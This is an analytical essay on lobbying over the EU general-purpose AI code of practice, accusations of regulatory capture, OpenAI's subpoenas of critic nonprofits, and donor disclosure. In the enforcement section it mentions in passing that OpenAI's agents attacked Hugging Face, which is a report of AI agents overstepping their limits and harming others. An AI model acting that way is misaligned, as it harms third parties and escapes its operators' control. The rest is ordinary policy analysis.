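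The second draft called for providers to carry out copyright due diligence on datasets they obtained from others and to publish summaries of their copyright policies, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In its February summary, Google asked that this due diligence and compliance with authors' requests to opt out of AI training be "subject to 'reasonable efforts'". The third draft, published 22 days later, called for providers to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets. It also replaced a ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright with a call for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final copyright chapter has no separate measure on third-party datasets.

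Here an investigator has the date of the request and the text before and after it, so the claim reaches step 2. The shared phrase "reasonable efforts" adds little, because lawyers use it constantly. The chairs may also have mostly finished rewriting the third draft by the time Google's summary went out, since the certification company NQA reported that the draft was due in the week of 17 February. But Google had also sent the German economics ministry a 102-page paper on 15 January, the deadline for comments on the second draft. Its length and date suggest it was a copy of Google's formal comments, which would have reached the chairs in time.

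Something similar happened with the second draft's key performance indicators, which measured whether a provider had done what it promised. Google said in its summary that they distracted from innovation and safety. The third draft removed them, according to LexisNexis (2025).

Rightsholders wanted a list of the individual works used in training, but they didn't get one. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that without such a list, authors couldn't file complaints or check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. COMMUNIA, an association that promotes the public domain, subtitled its piece *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* "copyright transparency is unwanted, and it shows". After the final version came out, Initiative Urheberrecht (2025), a German alliance of authors' organisations, wrote that the Code relied on an outdated tool, robots.txt,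 a file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid. It added that the drafters had ignored rightsholders' proposals for tightening an exception for open-source models.

### Counting wins and losses

Researchers could measure how far each version of the code moved towards each party's position (preference attainment), but they don't seem to have done so yet. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent", but cites commentary and news reports, not measurements. CAIDP counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft, which shows that the wording was soft but doesn't identify which parties influenced it.

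Counting accepted requests gives a simple but limited measure of influence. Four requests in Google's February summary can easily be traced into the third draft. The chairs accepted two of them, softer copyright duties and the end of the performance indicators. They partly accepted a third, on the list of risks, and refused the fourth, on outside assessment. If the partial acceptance counts as half, Google's success rate is about 60 percent. But the summary also made other requests, for example on trade secrets and energy data, and the four that are easy to trace are not a fair sample. The rate also weights every request equally, though Google may have cared far more about copyright than about performance indicators.

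A proper study would need all the submissions, coded by people who didn't know who had written them, and an estimate of what the chairs would have done without them. Many participants published their own submissions, but companies' confidential papers became known mostly through German disclosure rules and leaks.

### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged in April 2025 that tech companies had "structural advantages". Their evidence came from interviews with participants and from lobbying papers.

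Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. About half of the firms reportedly invited were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations had working group meetings and plenaries, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer, but couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. Sources said that the AI Office promised to circulate minutes of the company workshops but never did. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and an Article 19 representative said they were told that only minor changes were still possible.

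The groups also criticised three consultancies that the Commission had hired to help run the process. Microsoft had chosen one, Wavestone, to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and named it a partner of the year in 2024. Accenture, which works with several model developers, had bought the second, Intellera. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large tech firms as paying members. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising hundreds of submissions can affect which arguments the drafters notice, but the report contains no evidence that the consultants distorted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not illegal and don't automatically create a conflict of interest, but may be politically problematic.

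In June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). At the end of that month, Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that the Commission was again giving a few leading US companies privileged access as it finished the text (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

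The Commission hadn't replied to the campaigners' questions when they published, and Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported in June that they were still accusing it of not responding. But the existence of the workshops was public. The Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) said that each draft reflected the views of participants in the working groups and the "Provider Workshops". In the first draft, the chairs described themselves as independent and said they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. With the third, they invited further comments through a survey, working group meetings and provider workshops.

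Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain defended the arrangement as a possible compromise. The Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society, and the companies got direct access in return for its inclusion. Google made the opposite complaint to the campaigners', telling the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were heavily outnumbered, but they weren't outweighed in the time they spent with the Code's authors.

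There is good evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't prove that access weakened the code. The companies had the same access when they argued against outside assessment, and lost. Their ability to refuse to sign probably mattered more. A civil society participant told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed out, so the drafters had to offer "enough to get them to sign".

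Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Commission had begun to promote deregulation, and in February 2025 Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", a week after Meta and Google had criticised it. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the code (Euronews, 2025). The third draft was already out, so the letter can't explain the changes made before March, but it could have affected the final version. The Trump administration had also been threatening tariffs over EU digital rules since February.

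### The companies' opposite complaint

Campaigners said the code narrowed the Act, but companies said it went beyond what the Act required. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Google's summary said the code contained ideas that lawmakers had "debated and rejected". A legal analysis in Verfassungsblog in April 2025 partly supported the companies, arguing that the third draft exceeded the duties in the Act and that the Commission's drafting process conflicted with EU procedural law.

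Whether the companies or the campaigners were right depends on the term of the code. The companies had a case on outside assessment, since the Act requires evaluation but its preamble allows testing to be internal or external, so a code that makes external testing the default goes further than the Act. The campaigners had the better argument on discrimination, because the Act itself treats harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk. Each side could cite the Act on copyright, because it requires a policy for complying with copyright law but doesn't specify how thoroughly a provider has to check other people's datasets.

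The final code states that it doesn't create new duties or extend existing ones, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. That is the companies' position, though the statement also protects the Commission from a legal challenge. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, said that the text was simpler and closer to the Act than early drafts, but it still feared difficult risk checks and a lot of bureaucracy (*EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter*, 2025). The trade association CCIA said that the code still imposed "a disproportionate burden" (IPWatchdog, *EU Publishes Code of Practice*, 2025). Bitkom's statement is more informative, because lobbyists who expect another round of rules have little reason to admit that the last round went their way.

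### Who signed

A day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided (Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*). Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists the outcome:

- **Signed in full:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, among others.
- **Signed in part:** Elon Musk's xAI, which accepted only the safety and security chapter.
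- **Refused:** Meta.

xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, and Meta has to do so for everything.

Google and Meta both hinted during the drafting that they might not sign. Google did sign, making commitments it had helped to shape, so its doubts may have been partly a bargaining position. Meta refused, even after the drafters had softened the text it objected to. If Meta's lobbying helped to soften the code, it did so only for its competitors, because Meta never made the commitments itself.

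A separate code on labelling AI-generated content had more than 180 signatories by August 2026. News reports sometimes call it just the "Code of Practice", but it belongs to a different part of the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and issue fines. Models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

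Campaigners and researchers had written to the Commission beforehand, urging it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that they wanted the message "on the record before the first decisions". She advised regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, but the Commission hasn't named them.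 The other set covered compliance with copyright law and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

The safety requests match Touzet's advice, but this is weak evidence that her letter influenced them, because the AI Office was always likely to begin with the most powerful models, especially after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Outside assessment, which companies had tried to make optional, was among the first subjects the AI Office asked about. The copyright requests could eventually give authors some of the information that the code did not. By October, though, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

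The argument over wording has also continued since the code was finished. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* interpreted the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report considers the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, much as a court would when interpreting a statute. It also compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist for dividing up responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. Companies that want to look compliant have good reason to follow such a checklist even if it isn't binding, so anyone who can influence the next interpretation can still affect what the signatories have promised.

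## When is outside influence called improper, and on what evidence?

While the EU code was being written, campaigners complained that companies had privileged access, and Google complained that other stakeholders outweighed the developers. Neither side alleged a crime. Writing to officials, commenting on drafts and paying for advocacy are all legal. People tend to call these activities improper when they suspect that a party is hiding its real purpose or whom it works for. Two such suspicions come up in arguments about AI safety rules: that large developers ask for the rules to shut out competitors, and that wealthy donors and rival companies steer the groups that criticise the developers.

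### The charge against the developers

A uniform safety rule burdens small companies more than large ones, which was one objection to turning the White House accord into law. As an invented example, suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. The larger company could support the rule at little cost and face fewer rivals afterwards.

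Since early 2025, senior officials in the Trump administration have accused AI companies of seeking regulation for their own advantage. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In October, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Replying to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

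The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made a more specific version of the argument at Georgetown University on 15 September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for a slower pace of development. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said, as quoted in CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He described this as his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

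The combination worried him because regulations can keep newcomers out, and an antitrust exemption can let the companies already in the market agree to compete less. On paper, an agreement to slow down for safety looks a lot like a cartel's agreement to produce less.

But Amodei wanted the government to issue only "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", not a general exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a longer version of the same Reuters story. Antitrust experts told Reuters that legal doctrines already allowed companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. If they were right, Amodei didn't need the waiver, which would make his request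 less useful to a would-be cartel but also harder to justify.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Such rules might burden smaller companies like Cohere, so Gomez has relevant experience and a commercial interest in the argument.

### The charge against the critics

Sacks has also complained of a "doomer industrial complex", his phrase for the people and organisations that warn about AI's dangers. OpenAI made a narrower version of this charge in May 2025, when its lawyers wrote to California's attorney general about the restructuring. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says that the company's most powerful detractors, including Elon Musk, "have sponsored a false narrative" to advance their own commercial interests.

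The letter doesn't identify any payment from Musk to the coalition whose petition it answers. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, complained to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk". Not For Private Gain, which ran the other campaign against the restructuring, told the newsletter that it had received no money from OpenAI's competitors, including Musk, and that none of its letters' signers worked for one.

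That summer OpenAI began using subpoenas in Musk's lawsuit to look for the evidence. Subpoenas are court-backed demands for documents or testimony, and each side in a US lawsuit can issue them to people who aren't parties to the case. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received one, according to an NBC News count cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

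The best-documented subpoenas went to Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode had filed an amicus brief, an outsider's submission to the court, supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, which the legislature was still debating. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner, according to Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*.

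OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post hostile to the company, reproduces them in full:

| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Limited to Musk or other named parties? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on Musk's part in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Coordination and messages with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
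| 4 | Donations from Musk or his organisations | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | Everything on OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| 7 | Everything on SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Musk's part in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Everything on Musk's February 2025 bid or any other attempt to buy OpenAI | Limited to takeover bids |

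Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, likewise told the San Francisco Standard that the critics kept dodging the question of who was really funding them, according to The Decoder.

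OpenAI had some reason to suspect a campaign by competitors, but not to link it to Encode. *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that a court filing in August 2025 showed Musk had asked Zuckerberg to help finance his $97 billion bid for OpenAI. This probably explains why Meta appears in the requests.

Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Encode's lawyers objected to the subpoena and handed over nothing, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon gave a slightly different account, writing that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond on others, and that the time for gathering evidence had since run out. The two accounts are compatible if the denials covered Musk and the refusals covered the broad requests.

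Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, received a similar subpoena at his home in Oklahoma, although he said neither he nor his organisation had any part in Musk's case. He wrote that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said it instead asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had talked to about the restructuring.

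Kwon replied that the Midas Project was one of several groups that had formed suddenly after Musk sued. Johnston said the group was 19 months old, which puts its founding around March 2024. Musk also first sued in 2024, so the dates don't refute Kwon. But the group existed well before OpenAI announced its restructuring plan that December, and a new watchdog would hardly have needed Musk's money to take an interest in OpenAI in 2024.

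Calvin believes that OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon called the subpoenas routine and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. He also defended the use of a sheriff's deputy as standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set. That explains the word "all", but not why a dispute between Musk and OpenAI required Encode's files on a state transparency bill. If OpenAI wanted only evidence of Musk's involvement, requests 1 to 4 and 8 would have been enough.

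Requests that went too far don't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. Lawyers often write broad demands to avoid missing something, and OpenAI apparently didn't press Encode after it refused. But OpenAI would also have had no reason to press if it only wanted to worry a small nonprofit. Only its internal messages could settle the motive, and its lawyers would probably treat those as privileged. Some OpenAI staff disliked how the requests looked, including Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment, who wrote that speaking out was possibly a risk to his whole career and that "this doesn't seem great".

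When Kwon defended the subpoenas in October 2025, he didn't point to any payment from Musk to Encode or the Midas Project. Before the 2026 trial of Musk's suit, he asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "anticompetitive behaviour" by Musk, not by the groups. Mediafax's *OpenAI solicită autorităților din California și Delaware*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters story, mentions Musk's approach to Zuckerberg but no funding of nonprofits. The groups' denials are self-interested, but a lawyer who lies in answer to a subpoena risks serious penalties, so Encode's denial deserves more weight than a press release would.

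### What a funding trail proves

If OpenAI had found a record of a donation to a group, it would have shown that the donor was able to support the group and probably wanted some of the same things. It wouldn't have shown that the donor told the group what to say, or that the group's work changed any rule.

A donation is weak evidence that the donor steers a group, because donors choose groups that already agree with them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is initially a 20 percent chance that a donor steers a particular group. If 90 percent of steered groups receive money from a donor who shares their aims, and 80 percent of independent groups with the same aims do too, finding the donation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The probability rises from 20 to 22 percent.

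A sudden change of position after the donation would be much better evidence. If half of steered groups would reverse their position but only 5 percent of independent ones would, a reversal multiplies the odds of steering by 10 and raises its probability to about 74 percent. Grant conditions, or a draft that the group received from the donor, could raise it further.

A group's change of position needs careful interpretation, even when there is a funding trail. When OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their California ballot measures in January 2026, Common Sense dropped its proposed ban on certain chatbots for minors, and OpenAI reportedly pledged at least $10 million to the joint campaign. Someone who knew only about the pledge and the change of position would conclude that OpenAI had bought the group's support.

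But the filed texts show that OpenAI made concessions too, and Common Sense had other reasons to settle, including OpenAI's rival measure. The pledge was also for the campaign, not for Common Sense's own use. It therefore proves only an alliance that both sides had already announced. It is almost no evidence of who proposed the limits on lawsuits, which remain the most suspicious part of the deal.

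Direct contact between two interested parties doesn't prove that they acted together. Musk and Zuckerberg both had plenty of money and ran companies that competed with OpenAI, and there is a record of Musk approaching Zuckerberg about his bid for OpenAI. Zuckerberg didn't join the bid, according to OpenAI's court filing. Most funding trails in AI policy are weaker evidence than such contact, including the links between METR and donors who have invested in Anthropic.

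The industry's side also spends money, and in larger amounts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported in 2025 that Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to support AI. The Center for AI Safety campaigns on the other side, so it had a reason to draw attention to the figure. As with the other side's money, this spending is evidence of what the donors want and can afford, but an investigator would still have to find a rule that it changed.

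### A stricter test of capture

People who make either accusation often call the result "regulatory capture", but they use the term differently. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper that warns against hasty AI regulation, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". By that standard, Not For Private Gain captured the attorneys general when it obtained a duty to put the mission first, and every company that got a clause softened in Brussels also engaged in capture. The definition covers all successful influence, so it can't distinguish proper influence from improper influence.

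Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of policy, give a narrower account in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. For them, an accuser has to show three things:

1. The industry intended to bend the rules in its favour and acted on that intention.
2. Policy moved towards what the industry wanted, and its action is a plausible cause.
3. The public lost by the change, judged against an account of the public interest that the accuser is prepared to defend.

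The third condition is usually the hardest, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill a great many people will judge the same rule very differently from someone who thinks it will mostly cure diseases. Accusers also leave out this condition more often than the others.

The test applies only to the industry that the rules cover, so a donor who funds a campaign for stricter rules can't capture a regulator in this sense. Such a donor's influence could still be harmful. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, points out that teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies could all pressure one to protect them from AI. An accuser would need a term other than capture for that kind of pressure, but the same three kinds of evidence.

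#### Testing the moat accusation

The charge that Anthropic promotes safety rules to protect itself from competitors is a good one to test, because senior officials have repeated it and a California safety law has since taken effect. Sacks complained about state regulation roughly two weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, SB 53. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risk.

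Anthropic's actions are easy to establish because it argues for safety rules in public, but its intent is much harder to establish. A company that sincerely fears a disaster and one that wants protection from competitors would both ask for regulation, so the request alone is weak evidence of its motive. Some of Anthropic's conduct fits the sincere explanation better, such as its promise to accept embedded evaluators even if no competitor did. But in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, partly because of competition, so commercial motives clearly matter to it. Internal messages about how a rule would affect smaller rivals would be far better evidence than either the promise or the dropped pledge.

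The charge is weaker on the second condition. SB 53 applies to the companies that Sacks accused and leaves out start-ups that don't build frontier models. A company trying to exclude small competitors would probably not have designed this law, although a start-up that grew into a frontier developer would have to comply. Anthropic also wasn't solely responsible for the bill, since Encode and others worked on it too. As for the antitrust waiver, the White House accord that followed Ferguson's speech contains no term on the pace of development, which Amodei wanted to discuss with his rivals.

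Ferguson himself supplied some evidence on the third condition. In August 2026, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, he called competition between developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. If he was right, the law hadn't yet done visible damage to competition, though seven months is a short time. Strong competition also gives the leading companies more reason to want protection.

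The accusation therefore fails the test for now. Past behaviour is also weak evidence against it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and have more often used existing rules to their advantage. This concession is more believable because the paper opposes a central regulator, and claiming that the industry was eager to capture one would have helped its case. The accusation would become stronger if Congress copied standards that the accord's signatories had written for themselves and applied them to much smaller companies.

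#### Capture that weakens a rule

The industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak, and SB 53 provides better evidence of this. While legislators were negotiating the bill, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already agreed to sign the code, so the exemption would have covered it. Calvin thought the exemption could have covered the other major developers too.

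Kwon described the letter as a request to harmonise the law with other standards. This is a reasonable argument, because the EU code is detailed and filing the same safety report three times has little benefit. But California would then have depended on officials in Brussels or Washington to enforce duties that its own legislature had written.

On the three-part test, OpenAI's action is on record and its letter leaves little doubt about what it wanted, but the shift in policy is less clear. The law that Newsom signed kept its main duties, and Lehane claimed only that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it and that the final version offered "a clearer path" to matching federal standards. To check his claim, an investigator would have to compare the versions of the bill before and after the letter. OpenAI seems to have tried for a broad exemption and got something much smaller.

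#### What researchers have studied

*Law Proofing the Future* cites a 2025 article in which Thomas Metcalf argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know little about a technology turn to people who understand it, and many of those people work for the companies. These conditions make capture more likely, but they don't show that it has happened in any given case, and regulators in many other technical industries face them too.

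In 2024 Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande looked for evidence on AI directly in an interview study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* People who work on policy can describe channels of influence that leave no documents, such as an official's habit of consulting the same few companies. But interviews measure influence as insiders perceive it, with the biases of any insider survey. They also can't show what rule officials would have written without the industry's influence, which is the comparison the second condition needs.

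Later studies use other evidence or examine other accusations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how public comments bring evidence to regulators, so it starts from documents with names and dates. Ferguson suspects that safety talk is a way to get rules, but a 2025 paper by Yew and Judge, subtitled *How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*, treats it as a way to avoid them. Both views could be right about different companies, or about the same company in different years.

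### Disclosure and small groups

OpenAI's basic question was legitimate, even if its subpoenas went too far. An attorney general who receives a letter demanding tougher terms for a developer should know if that developer's main competitor paid for it, including when the letter comes from a trade association or a professor. A short statement can be enough. For example, Platformer's column on the Trump administration opens by disclosing that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic. The relationship doesn't prove the column is biased, but readers can take it into account.

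But forcing groups to reveal everything can do harm. Johnston said that after the news coverage, insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project, which he thought could constrain a group's speech just as intimidation could. Calvin called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the things that have unsettled nonprofit leaders.

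It is hard to measure how many people this kind of pressure silences. Encode and the Midas Project both kept criticising OpenAI, and the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53 a few months later. But Johnston himself said that the subpoena might have worked if he had been a little less experienced, and any group that decided to keep quiet about OpenAI after reading about Calvin's dinner would have left no record. The demand for Johnston's contacts could also have discouraged former employees, who provide some of the best evidence about AI developers, from talking to watchdogs.

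In 2021 the US Supreme Court weighed the same trade-off when it struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, because the state was collecting far more than its investigations needed. Thezvi cites that case against request 2, on Encode's coordination with Musk, Meta and others, in what the newsletter calls a brief amateur legal analysis, prepared with help from ChatGPT. The ruling seems closer to request 5, which covered all of Encode's funders. A judge might not have applied it in the same way, though, because it concerned a demand by the state, not by a private company in a lawsuit. Still, a private company has a weaker claim than an attorney general to see its critics' donor lists, and OpenAI would have learned far more than it needed to test its suspicion.

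A narrower rule could answer OpenAI's question with much less risk. Anyone who asks an authority for particular terms could state whether more than a set share of their funding came from the company concerned, its competitors or major investors in any of these companies, and whether any of those parties helped write the request. The authority would check the statement, and the company would not see the donor list. Not For Private Gain's public statement about its funding and signatories comes close to this and placed almost no burden on the group. To be fair, the rule would also have to cover the companies' own allies, including trade associations and academics with industry grants.

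Donors could evade such a rule by passing money through another organisation, as Gyges suspects happened with the RAND grant to METR. An authority could ask about the original source when the sum is large, but small groups often don't know where a foundation got its money. The rule also wouldn't cover a donor with strong opinions and no stake in any AI company. Such a donor may have a lot of influence on AI policy, but it's harder to say what a conflict-of-interest form should ask them.
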